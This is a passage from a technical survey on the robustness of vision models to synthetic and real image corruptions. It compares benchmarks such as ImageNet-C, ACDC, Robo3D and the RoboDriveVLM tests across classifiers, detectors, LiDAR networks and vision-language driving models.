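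The two teams mostly measured different things. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, so there is little reason to expect resistance to noise or blur to help on it. Mintun and colleagues suggested that gains carry over only when a network represents the synthetic and real corruptions similarly. They measured this similarity for augmentations, using a metric called minimal sample distance. They offered this as a possible explanation and did not test it on real corruptions.

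Results from both teams fit the idea that augmentation helps most when it changes images in ways that resemble the real shift. Hendrycks and colleagues found that networks trained on photographs of North American shop fronts made about twice as many errors on French ones. No augmentation method helped much, which makes sense because French shops differ in architecture and design. Taori and colleagues found that DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Renditions change an object's texture, as many augmentations do.

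### Choosing corruptions that predict natural shifts

If a benchmark predicts only the shifts it resembles, a wider mix of corruptions might predict more shifts. *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) tested this with 40 synthetic corruptions. The paper used its overlapping score to sort them into six groups, so that training on one corruption tends to help with others in its group. Five groups roughly correspond to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained damage and colour changes, and the sixth is a mixture.

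They then drew thousands of random benchmarks from these groups. For each benchmark, they measured the correlation between the accuracy that 21 models lost on it and the accuracy those models lost on five natural test sets. Benchmarks with three corruptions from each of the six groups had an average correlation of 0.748, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C. Balanced benchmarks also had a higher correlation than unbalanced ones of the same size, at 0.740 with two corruptions per group and 0.680 for the least balanced.

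These are modest improvements, and on ImageNetV2 the new benchmarks did worse than ImageNet-C, with a correlation of 0.785 against 0.857. Taori and colleagues had reported a much lower correlation, 0.24, between ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2. The two teams used different models, but the difference is probably mainly because Laugros and colleagues compared raw losses of accuracy, without removing what clean accuracy already predicts. Their high correlation may show little more than that generally better models do better on both tests.

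Their five natural test sets contain ordinary photographs, pictures that ResNet-50 misclassifies, objects in unusual poses, artistic renditions and sketches. None consists of degraded photographs, so a benchmark that predicts performance on these sets may not predict performance on photographs taken in fog.

### Real snow, fog and darkness

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared synthetic corruptions with real bad weather. They tested 26 combinations of segmentation design and backbone, from the 2015 UNet to recent transformers. The models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes photographed in ordinary weather in Germany and neighbouring countries.

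The team measured each model's mIoU on two test sets. The first was the Cityscapes validation set with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions applied at severity 3. They chose that level because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. The second was ACDC, a set of photographs of similar streets at night and in rain, snow and fog. They then calculated the correlation between the two scores across models.

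| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic snow ranked the models much as real snow did, although the two look different to people. The low figure for night is unsurprising, because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter and night makes them darker. The frost corruption, which overlays a partly transparent photograph of frost, matched real fog better than synthetic fog did, but that comparison is uncertain. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.349 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.65.

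Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy "for relative analysis", meaning for comparing models. They also write that researchers do not need to photograph such conditions in the real world. That goes too far, because a correlation across models shows whether a test ranks them correctly, but not how badly they will fail. Suppose three models score 60%, 50% and 40% on synthetic corruptions and 35%, 30% and 25% on real ones. The correlation is 1, but the best model's synthetic score is 25 points higher than its real one.

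Much of the overall correlation may also come from differences in general model quality, since the models range from old and weak to new and strong, and the comparison uses raw scores instead of effective robustness. A developer could reasonably use synthetic corruptions to shortlist models, but would still need real photographs of fog and darkness to know how the chosen model performs in those conditions.

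### Fog that thickens with distance

One likely reason for the poor match on fog is that the ImageNet-C version ignores distance. Real fog hides a far building more than a near car. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, built 20 corruptions, most of which take the shape of the scene into account. Their fog uses a standard optical model:

$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,(1-t(x)),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}.$$

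R(x) is the clean picture at pixel x, A is the light that the fog scatters towards the camera, and d(x) is the distance to the object at that pixel. β sets how thick the fog is, and t(x) is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. If β is 0.03 per metre, 74% of the light from a car 10 metres away reaches the camera, compared with 5% from a building 100 metres away.

To simulate defocus, the software divides the scene into layers by distance, keeps one region sharp, and blurs each layer more the further it lies from that region. To simulate camera motion, it renders the scene from several points along a path and combines the views, so near objects smear more than far ones. ImageNet has no depth measurements, so Kar and colleagues estimated depth from each image with a separate network, MiDaS. They called the resulting benchmark ImageNet-3DCC.

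Their check of realism is limited. They ran a network that estimates surface orientation on 200 of their refocused pictures and on versions made in Adobe After Effects, a commercial visual effects program. The network's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80, higher than with ordinary defocus blur. But After Effects pictures are also synthetic, and the check did not cover fog.

Robust networks rank in broadly the same order on ImageNet-3DCC as on ImageNet-C, but some gains are smaller. ANT beats AugMix on ImageNet-C but only matches it on ImageNet-3DCC, and adding DeepAugment to AugMix helps much less on ImageNet-3DCC. Both results suggest that the gains on ImageNet-C are partly specific to its flat, uniform corruptions.

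Depth-aware corruptions can also be used for training. In the surface-orientation task, adding them to ordinary corruptions during training lowered a network's error on the After Effects pictures from 6.50 to 4.94. Some of that gain is expected, since both the training and the test included refocused pictures. On ordinary photographs from the internet, the addition raised the error slightly, from 23.67 to 24.65 degrees. These experiments have not yet shown that depth-aware fog better predicts how models rank in real fog. Agnihotri and colleagues plan to add the depth-aware corruptions to their comparison.

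### Photographs taken by blind people

Weather datasets use images from drivers' cameras, but many everyday photographs are poor for other reasons. In *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, Bafghi and Gurari built the VizWiz-Classification test set from 8,900 phone photographs that blind people had taken to ask remote helpers what was in front of them. Crowdworkers labelled the photographs using 200 ImageNet classes, and a model's answer counts as correct if it matches any object in the picture. Earlier crowdworkers had also recorded flaws for most of the photographs.

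Bafghi and Gurari tested 100 ImageNet models. The last column below shows roughly how much lower their accuracy was on photographs with each flaw than on flawless ones. A photograph can have several flaws.

| Flaw | Photographs | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Poor framing | 3,755 | 7.5 points |
| Blur | 2,528 | 6.0 |
| Rotation | 1,112 | 14.6 |
| Too bright | 320 | 11.1 |
| Too dark | 287 | 5.3 |
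| Obscured | 169 | 17.5 |

The figures for bright, dark and obscured photographs are uncertain because there are so few such photographs. Blur is common, but the most common flaw is poor framing, which ImageNet-C does not cover. ImageNet-C also omits rotation, which lowers accuracy by more than twice as much as blur. A benchmark can simulate each of its corruptions perfectly and still omit the problems that a particular group of users encounters most often.

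Across 90 models, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet-C's synthetic blurs went with about 0.42 extra points on the blurred VizWiz photographs. For all corruptions together, the figure was 0.56. Gains on ImageNet-C thus carry over at roughly half their size, which is close to the result for augmentation methods on Real Blurry Images. Because the two sets of photographs were collected separately, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

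Models trained with methods designed for robustness were 0.2 points less accurate on flawed photographs than the general trend predicted from their ImageNet-C scores, while models trained on more data were 4.6 points more accurate than predicted. Bafghi and Gurari suspect that developers have tuned their robustness methods too closely to synthetic corruptions. The weak results on C-bar fit this explanation, but VizWiz differs from ImageNet in more than image quality. The models lost about 32 points of accuracy between ImageNet and the flawless VizWiz photographs, and only about 10 more between flawless and flawed ones. Most of the loss therefore comes from differences unrelated to visible flaws, such as cluttered scenes or unfamiliar viewpoints, which robustness to noise or blur would not fix.

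### Varying the camera instead of the file

Everyday photographs rarely come with a clean copy of the same scene, so it is hard to tell what caused a classifier's failure. As a compromise, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographed each one repeatedly. Between shots they switched the ceiling lights on or off and changed the camera sensor's sensitivity to light (ISO), the shutter speed and the width of the lens opening. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs with real sensor noise and exposure errors.

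A ResNet-50 was fine-tuned on different mixtures of images to test whether familiar remedies help. The next table gives its accuracy on a 200-class subset.

| Pictures used for fine-tuning | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| With colour edits, DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Half replaced by camera photographs | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
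| Both changes | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

The digital augmentations raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 6.4 points but did not improve it on the camera photographs. Training on camera photographs improved accuracy on other camera photographs but hardly at all on ImageNet-C. Each kind of training helped mainly on tests that resembled it, as Mintun and colleagues would predict. Some of the gain on ImageNet-ES is unsurprising, since the training photographs came from the same room and screen as the test photographs.

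In the same paper, however, a released ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix correctly classified 61.4% of the photographs taken with manual settings, against 50.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Baek and colleagues list the released network as pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k, which could explain part of the gain. Augmentation may also help on real photographs when used throughout training, while fine-tuning on a small set of pictures may be too brief to show this.

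Larger models pretrained on more data did much better. The largest DINOv2 network, with 1.1 billion parameters, reached 79.6% on the same photographs. But good camera settings could improve accuracy as much as using a large model. EfficientNet-B0, with 5 million parameters, averaged 58.1% over all the settings and reached 83.8% at the best ones. Baek and colleagues chose those settings using the test labels, so 83.8% is an upper bound that a real camera, which has no labels, would struggle to reach.

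With the camera's automatic exposure, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored only 32.2%, worse than its average over the manual settings. The network had trouble with some photographs that looked clear to people and did well on some washed-out ones. However, the camera was photographing a bright screen in a dark room, which is an unusual scene for automatic exposure. A screen also emits light, whereas most objects only reflect it. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that real objects or printed photographs would make a more realistic test.

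## How do corruptions affect the perception systems of self-driving cars?

A classifier gives one label per image, but a self-driving car has to detect, for example, that three people are crossing ahead and where each of them is. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence score. A segmentation network labels every pixel, for example as road, pavement or person. Both usually reuse a backbone network that was first trained to classify ImageNet images, so noise, blur and snow may degrade them as they degrade classifiers.

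### Scoring boxes and pixels

Testers compare a predicted box with the true one by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A predicted box of the right size but shifted sideways by a third of its width has an IoU of exactly 0.5, a common pass mark.

They then go down the detector's list of boxes, starting with the most confident. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are right, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. Average precision (AP) is the average of precision over all levels of recall. Suppose a test contains four cars, and a detector's list has two correct boxes, then a wrong one, then another correct one. It finds the first two cars at 100% precision and the third at 75%. It misses the fourth, which counts as zero, so its AP is 69%. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over classes.

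Segmentation networks get the same kind of score per class, computed on pixels:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\text{correct pixels}}{\text{correct}+\text{missed}+\text{wrongly added pixels}}.$$

Because mIoU averages over classes, it gives "person" as much weight as "road", even though people cover far fewer pixels.

### Detectors in artificial winter

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at five severities to the detection datasets Pascal VOC and COCO, which contain everyday scenes, and Cityscapes, which contains street scenes. They scored each detector by its average AP over all corruptions, and by that average as a share of its clean AP. Neither score uses a reference network such as AlexNet.

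The table gives AP for Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, a standard detector that proposes regions and then classifies them. The last two columns are for the detector trained on the ordinary images plus a copy of each one restyled as in Stylized-ImageNet.

| Dataset | Clean | Corrupted | Share kept | Clean, with repainted copies | Corrupted, with repainted copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
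| Pascal VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% | 80.4 | 56.2 |
| COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% | 34.6 | 20.4 |
| Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% | 36.3 | 17.2 |

Performance fell most on the street scenes, which Michaelis and colleagues note contain many small objects. The Pascal scores are higher partly because any box with an IoU above 0.5 counts as correct on that dataset, whereas scores on the other two are averaged over thresholds up to 0.95.

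On COCO, a better backbone helped more on corrupted images than a better detection stage did. Replacing the ResNet-50 backbone with a large ResNeXt-101 raised AP by 5.0 points on clean images and 5.2 on corrupted ones. Cascade Mask R-CNN, which keeps the ResNet-50 but refines its boxes in several steps, gained 4.9 points on clean images but only 2.5 on corrupted ones, because the later stages cannot recover detail that the backbone has already lost.

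Adding repainted copies of the training images raised average precision (AP) on corrupted Cityscapes images by 41%, with almost no loss on clean images. Training only on the repainted copies lowered clean AP from 36.4 to 28.5.

Michaelis and colleagues also tested the method on other driving scenes. For a detector trained by day, AP fell from 30.0 to 21.5 at night, and adding repainted copies raised it to 22.5, recovering about an eighth of the loss. In the thickest fog of Foggy Cityscapes, AP fell from 36.4 to 18.7, and repainted copies recovered over 40% of the loss. They count both night and fog as natural conditions, but the fog in Foggy Cityscapes is computer-generated, although more carefully than the fog in ImageNet-C. Rain had almost no effect, probably because many pictures labelled rainy show only a wet road.

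### Labelling every pixel

Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, trained networks on clean Cityscapes images and tested them under 19 corruptions. They thought the ImageNet-C corruptions were unrealistic, so they added some of their own, including camera noise that is stronger in dark areas, as in real photographs, and blur that grows towards the edges of the image, as with a real lens.

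The table gives mIoU averaged over all severities, except for noise, where the average covers only the three mildest. The second network is the first with one module replaced by a design from an automated search that maximised accuracy on clean images.

| Network | Clean | Fog | Snow | JPEG | Gaussian noise | Camera noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | 78.6 | 64.1 | 18.8 | 40.2 | 14.9 | 50.2 |
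| DeepLabv3+, searched module | 78.8 | 64.0 | 14.4 | 32.0 | 7.3 | 42.4 |
| PSPNet | 78.8 | 34.4 | 8.4 | 21.4 | 11.0 | 32.4 |
| GSCNN | 80.9 | 67.9 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 5.5 | 29.7 |

GSCNN was the best of twelve networks on clean pictures but the worst under Gaussian noise. The module found by search raised the score by 0.2 points on clean pictures but halved it under Gaussian noise, which suggests that the search fitted the design to clean data. Lens blur lowered most networks' scores by only about two points. Realistic camera noise also did far less damage than Gaussian noise, but nobody matched the two in strength, so the camera noise may have been weaker.

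Some parts of DeepLabv3+ made it more robust to corruptions on street scenes. One is its atrous convolutions, whose filters have gaps between the pixels they read. Blur makes neighbouring pixels nearly identical, so a filter that skips neighbours gathers more information. Removing the gaps lowered mIoU under Gaussian noise from 14.9 to 7.7. On Pascal VOC, however, atrous convolutions did not help against blur, and on ADE20K, a large set of varied scenes, none of the design choices made much difference.

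Newer designs lose somewhat less performance on corrupted images. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the mIoU of the transformer-based Mask2Former fell from 79.3 on clean Cityscapes images to 40.8 on corrupted ones, while that of DeepLabv3+ fell from 78.6 to 36.2. On COCO, the detector YOLOv8s kept 55% of its clean score, and Faster R-CNN kept 47%.

In the same tests, gains on synthetic corruptions were much smaller in real weather. Yang and colleagues applied their filter-replacing method to six segmentation networks and tested them on corrupted Cityscapes pictures and on ACDC's photographs of real fog, rain, snow and night. The method raised mIoU by an average of 4.1 points on the synthetic corruptions but only 0.9 points on ACDC. Mask2Former gained the most on the synthetic corruptions (6.3 points) but lost 0.2 points on ACDC. Agnihotri and colleagues found that segmentation models rank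 in a fairly similar order on synthetic corruptions and in real weather, but a method's gain on the first does not necessarily carry over to the second.

### Detectors in real bad weather

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, used real rather than synthetic corruptions. They trained five detectors to find cars, buses, trucks and people in about 12,400 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a set of dashboard-camera videos, and tested them on ACDC with an IoU threshold of 0.5.

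| Detector | mAP, clear day | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Average mAP, bad conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | no loss | −24% | −24% | −54% | 50.9 |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | −0.2% | −25% | −23% | −53% | 50.1 |
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | no loss | −29% | −24% | −58% | 43.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | no loss | −19% | −16% | −50% | 45.0 |
| DETR | 28.0 | −3% | −35% | −24% | −63% | 19.2 |

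Mahin and colleagues rank Faster R-CNN as the most robust because it keeps the largest share of its clear-day score, 80%. YOLO11m keeps 75% but still scores higher than Faster R-CNN in bad conditions. DETR, a transformer, comes last by both measures. Its score of 28.0 on clear days suggests that the shared training settings did not suit it, so its ranking is weak evidence about transformers in general.

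This comparison could hide a real loss in performance from fog, because the clear and foggy pictures come from different datasets. The clear pictures contain about 11 cars each and the foggy ones 4, and a less crowded scene is probably easier. A fair comparison would need pictures of the ACDC streets on a clear day.

The losses at night, however, are too large for such differences to explain easily. AP for cars fell by 22% to 34%, depending on the detector, and AP for people fell by 35% to 49%. AP for trucks fell by up to 91%, but the night pictures contain only 22 trucks and 57 buses, so the figures for these two classes are very uncertain.

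The study also measured calibration. The three YOLO detectors had an expected calibration error below 0.03 in every condition, while Faster R-CNN's rose from 0.20 on clear days to 0.28 in rain and DETR's from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. But the measure covers only the boxes that a detector draws, so good calibration doesn't warn the car about pedestrians the detector misses. At night, YOLO11m had a calibration error of 0.014 but found only 36% of the people in the pictures, down from 55% by day.

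### Two sensors, two ways to fail

A box drawn around an object in a camera image does not show how far away the object is, so many test vehicles also carry LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. LiDAR produces a point cloud, a set of points in space that mark the surfaces the pulses hit. Rain, snow and fog scatter the pulses, so some points vanish and false ones appear.

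The usual corruption tests for 3D object detection come from a 2023 benchmark by Dong and colleagues. According to *RoboFusion* (2024), the benchmark applies 27 corruptions of camera and LiDAR data to the validation sets of existing driving datasets and leaves the training data clean. KITTI-C builds on KITTI, which has a front camera and LiDAR, and nuScenes-C builds on nuScenes, which has six cameras covering all directions around the car. *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review, lists a third version for the Waymo dataset. Researchers still use these tests. For example, *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (September 2026) reports results on all 27 corruptions.

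*Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares detectors on three of the KITTI-C corruptions. The table gives average precision (AP) for cars at moderate difficulty, averaged over five severities.

| Detector | Sensors | Clean | Rain | Fog | Strong sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImVoxelNet | camera | 11.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 10.1 |
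| PV-RCNN | LiDAR | 84.4 | 51.6 | 79.5 | 79.9 |
| Focals Conv-F | both | 85.9 | 41.3 | 44.6 | 81.0 |
| LoGoNet | both | 85.0 | 55.8 | 67.5 | 75.5 |
| DiffFusion | both | 85.1 | 60.3 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

Detectors that use a single camera are poor at 3D object detection even in good weather, because they have to guess distance. Adding a camera to LiDAR helps very little on clean data, where Focals Conv-F, which uses both sensors, scores 1.5 points higher than the LiDAR-only PV-RCNN. In fog, Focals Conv-F scores 35 points lower than PV-RCNN. A detector trained to combine clean data from two sensors doesn't learn to rely less on one when its data are corrupted, so the corrupted image spoils the combined result.

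DiffFusion, which He and colleagues propose, tries to repair the data first. A diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into pictures step by step, produces a cleaner version of the weather-damaged picture. A detector finds objects in that version, and a second network uses their locations to fill in missing LiDAR points. Finally, the method aligns the camera and LiDAR maps of the scene. The repairs slow processing from 6.2 to 4.3 scenes per second on a high-end graphics card.

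In fog, DiffFusion scores 73.4, lower than two detectors that use only LiDAR, PV-RCNN (79.5) and SECOND (74.1). This contradicts the claim by He and colleagues that DiffFusion has the best results under all the corrupted conditions.

He and colleagues also tested the KITTI-trained detectors on 442 scenes of real fog from DENSE, a dataset recorded in northern Europe. DiffFusion scored 31.9, SECOND 30.5, PV-RCNN 13.8 and Focals Conv-F 4.3. PV-RCNN, the best in artificial fog, came sixth of eight in real fog. They attribute the low scores to the difference between artificial and real fog. Without scores for clear DENSE scenes, though, we can't tell whether different roads and equipment caused part of the fall.

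Tests that corrupt only the cameras show more clearly how much fusion helps when one sensor fails. Many driving systems merge the views from several cameras into a bird's-eye view, a map of the car's surroundings seen from above. RoboBEV, a benchmark for such systems, corrupts the camera images with fog, snow, darkness and failures such as a dead camera. *RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a similar set of tests on BEVFormer, which has only cameras, and BEVFusion, which adds LiDAR. It reports the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in the position, size, heading and speed of each object.

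| System | Clean | Snow | Dark | Noise | Dead cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 51.8 | 30.2 | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.8 |
| BEVFormer with RESBev | 53.3 | 50.9 | 51.3 | 50.9 | 51.2 |
| BEVFusion | 70.9 | 51.9 | 52.8 | 53.1 | 52.4 |
| BEVFusion with RESBev | 71.7 | 71.9 | 70.3 | 71.0 | 70.6 |

BEVFusion keeps about 74% of its clean score under these four corruptions, while BEVFormer keeps 56%, so the second sensor, a laser, clearly helps. But BEVFusion still loses about 18 points, even though the corruptions, as Zhuo and colleagues describe them, alter only the camera images and leave its laser data intact.

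*MultiCorrupt* (2024) tests LiDAR-camera fusion systems by applying weather and other corruptions at several severities to both the LiDAR and the camera data in nuScenes.

### Guessing the present from the past

RESBev uses the fact that a street changes little in a fraction of a second. It predicts the current bird's-eye map from the previous one and the car's own movement, then compares this prediction with the map computed from the corrupted images. It adds the parts of that map that seem consistent to the prediction, using a learned weight.

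Zhuo and colleagues trained RESBev on fog, excess brightness, lost frames and two kinds of adversarial attack. They tested it on five corruptions that were not in its training data: the four in the table and a third kind of attack. Over those four, BEVFormer averages 29.2 without RESBev and 51.1 with it, which is close to the clean score. BEVDiffuser, an earlier repair method, reaches 44.7.

Those corruptions were new to RESBev, but most were not very different from the ones in training. Brightness multiplies every pixel value by a number above 1, and darkness by a number below 1. A lost frame replaces one camera's picture with another camera's, and a dead camera replaces it with black. By the standard that Mintun and colleagues proposed for classifiers, only the noise is clearly unlike anything in training.

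Zhuo and colleagues also added RESBev to LSS, an older bird's-eye-view system, and measured how well it marked the areas that vehicles occupy. Its intersection over union (IoU) was between 28.3 and 28.4 under all seven natural corruptions, including fog and dead cameras. Such similar scores suggest that the output depends mostly on the predicted map and little on the current picture. The prediction alone scored 26.7, compared with 29.0 for the full method.

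Relying on past observations works well for cars that were already in view, which make up most of any test, but it cannot work for a child who has just run out from behind a parked van. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction cannot anticipate sudden events, and they rely on the comparison with current images to catch them. An average over all vehicles does not show how often that comparison succeeds.

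### When the laser data degrade

LiDAR has its own corruption benchmark, Robo3D, with eight types at three severities. Three imitate fog, snow and wet ground, two imitate motion blur and missing laser beams, and three imitate sensor faults and differences, such as crosstalk, in which a sensor picks up stray pulses. In *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment*, Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues (2026) used the same training recipe to retrain ten networks that label every point in a LiDAR point cloud, then tested most of them on these corruptions.

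The reported mCE uses MinkowskiNet, a network that divides space into small cubes, as its baseline instead of AlexNet. FRNet and CENet are projection-based networks, which first flatten the point cloud into an image. The average in the table is the plain mean of the mIoU scores that Abou Haidar and colleagues list for the eight nuScenes corruptions.

| Network | Clean mIoU | Average under corruption | mCE | Motion blur | Crosstalk |
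|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinkowskiNet | 73.5 | 56.4 | 100.0 | 73.4 | 26.6 |
| FRNet | 75.1 | 60.5 | 103.7 | 39.9 | 65.8 |
| HARP-NeXt | 77.1 | 59.9 | 105.7 | 34.9 | 67.3 |
| WaffleIron | 76.1 | 55.4 | 106.7 | 59.5 | 33.1 |
| CENet | 73.3 | 55.7 | 112.8 | 58.3 | 60.9 |

MinkowskiNet is the reference for mCE, so it scores 100, and no network beats it. FRNet, the most robust projection-based network, is slightly worse at 103.7, yet by plain average it is four points better than MinkowskiNet. Motion blur reverses the ranking because MinkowskiNet loses almost nothing under it, so its error is small and FRNet's is 2.26 times as large. Over the other seven corruptions, FRNet's mCE would be about 86. Dividing by AlexNet's errors causes the same problem on ImageNet-C.

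MinkowskiNet and FRNet fail in nearly opposite conditions. MinkowskiNet would be the better choice for a vehicle that shakes, but FRNet would be better in snow, where it scores 66.5 and MinkowskiNet scores 40.4.

Moving to another city lowered the networks' scores more than any of these corruptions. Abou Haidar and colleagues tested the networks on ParisLuco3D, a dataset recorded there with the same model of LiDAR as nuScenes. FRNet's mIoU fell to 28.5 and MinkowskiNet's to 32.5. Some of the recordings include rain, but rain alone is unlikely to account for losses of this size. When trained on SemanticKITTI, which uses a LiDAR with twice as many beams, FRNet scored only 3.4, although it had tied for the best mCE on the corrupted version of SemanticKITTI.

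Processing speed further limits the choice of network. The nuScenes LiDAR produces 20 scans per second, but the fastest network in the corruption tests processed only 14 per second on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer built for vehicles and robots.

### Drivers built on language models

Some recent systems skip separate detection and segmentation. Instead, a vision-language model takes images of the road and text as input and outputs the path the car should follow as text. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on nuScenes scenes with six corruptions (darkness, brightness, fog, snow, rain and motion blur) and compared them with UniAD and VAD, two neural networks that plan a path without language. It measured path error, the average distance in metres between the predicted path and the human driver's path over the next three seconds, and collision rate, the share of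 predicted paths that would hit something.

| Driver | Path error, clean | Path error, corrupted | Collision rate, clean | Collision rate, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.13% | 0.65% |
| VAD | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.29% | 0.45% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.58% | 0.56% |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.18% | 0.25% |
| RoboDriveVLM, with LiDAR and radar | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.14% | 0.18% |

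The corrupted columns show averages over the six corruptions. Liao and colleagues conclude that driving systems based on language models handle corrupted images better. Consistent with this, UniAD's collision rate grows fivefold under corruption, while DriveVLM's grows by about half. But because most such systems are closed, the researchers rebuilt DriveVLM and OpenEMMA from published descriptions, so the figures apply to these versions.

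A ratio to the clean score can mislead, as OpenEMMA shows. Its collision rate does not rise under corruption, but it is already the highest of the six models on clean images. OpenEMMA may be steady because it also receives the car's speed and curvature over the past five seconds as text. Cars usually keep moving as they were, so a model can predict a fair path from that text without seeing the road. DriveVLM also receives the past two seconds of the car's path. Steady scores may therefore come from information that fog cannot damage, and testing each model without images would show how much its score depends on that information.

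The test is also easier than driving. Every prediction starts from a recording of a human driver, and the other road users behave as they did in the recording, so an error never puts the car in a worse position for the next decision.

Corrupted text harmed RoboDriveVLM more than corrupted images did. When Liao and colleagues deleted words from the instructions, the model's path error rose from 0.39 to 1.35 metres. When they altered the instructions as an attacker might, it gave no usable path for 2,916 of 5,689 frames. A form of test-time adaptation, which trains the model briefly on 32 test samples using its own most confident answers, cut the number of frames without a usable path to 32 and kept the collision rate below 0.2% when images were corrupted. Liao and colleagues also cite DriveBench, a benchmark that tests vision-language models on questions about corrupted driving scenes instead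 of on paths.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Tesla's camera-based driver assistance system, sold as Full Self-Driving, after reports of four crashes. In each, a car using the system had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

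An opening notice gives the reasons for an investigation, not its findings. The reports show that these conditions occur on real roads while such a system is in control, and that the consequences can be fatal. Four crashes do not give a crash rate, which would require the distance driven in similar conditions. Judging that rate would require a comparison with human drivers, who also crash in fog and glare. The reports also do not show what failed. The cameras may not have recorded the pedestrian, the detector may have missed a figure that was visible in the image, or the software may have detected enough but not slowed down, with a driver who trusted it too much. Only the detector's failure would be a failure of corruption robustness as the benchmarks measure it. Identifying the cause would require the video from each crash and a rerun of the software on it.

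## Do vision-language models cope better with degraded images?

Vision-language models connect pictures with text, and they come in two kinds. CLIP and similar models turn pictures and sentences into embeddings, and label a picture with the class whose text embedding is closest to the picture's. Models such as LLaVA and Qwen3-VL answer questions in text. In most of them, a vision encoder turns the picture into a series of embeddings, roughly one per patch. A small network called a projector converts these into a form a language model can process together with the question, and the language model writes the answer.

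### Classes that draw together

CLIP's accuracy falls as corruption gets stronger. *BATCLIP* (2024) reports this for both a ResNet and a transformer version, and the transformer classified only 37.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the strongest Gaussian noise. In *Mint*, Bao, Deng and He measured 39.6% accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 for CLIP's ViT-L/14. Press and colleagues measured 40.1% at that severity for a smaller ViT-B trained as an ordinary classifier. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet labels, but it shows that learning from web captions does not guarantee robustness.

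To find out what goes wrong inside CLIP, Bao, Deng and He measured how far apart its picture embeddings lie. Let $\bar z_c$ be the average embedding of the $n_c$ pictures in class c, $\bar z$ the average over all pictures, and C the number of classes. Then

$$V_{\text{inter}}=\frac1C\sum_{c}\|\bar z_c-\bar z\|^2,\qquad V_{\text{intra}}=\frac1C\sum_{c}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in c}\|z_i-\bar z_c\|^2 .$$

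The inter-class variance is large when the classes lie far apart, and the intra-class variance is large when images of the same class differ a lot. If the average embeddings of two classes are 0.6 apart, each lies 0.3 from the midpoint, so the inter-class variance is 0.3² = 0.09. If a corruption reduces the distance to 0.2, the inter-class variance falls to 0.01.

The intra-class and inter-class variances of the embeddings both fell as severity rose, for all 15 corruption types. Embeddings of dog pictures moved closer to each other, but also closer to embeddings of truck pictures. Bao, Deng and He call this embedding variance collapse. Across 76 conditions on CIFAR-100-C (15 types at five severities, plus clean pictures), the correlation between accuracy and inter-class variance was 0.98. A high correlation is unsurprising because stronger corruption lowers both accuracy and variance, but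 the correlation between accuracy and intra-class variance was lower, at 0.86.

Their explanation depends on CLIP scaling every embedding to length 1. If more of the embedding describes the corruption, less of it can describe the object. In a simplified model with two classes, the inter-class variance approaches

$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2+d_{\text{irr}}+s^2\|\delta\|^2+s^2 d_{\text{noise}}},$$

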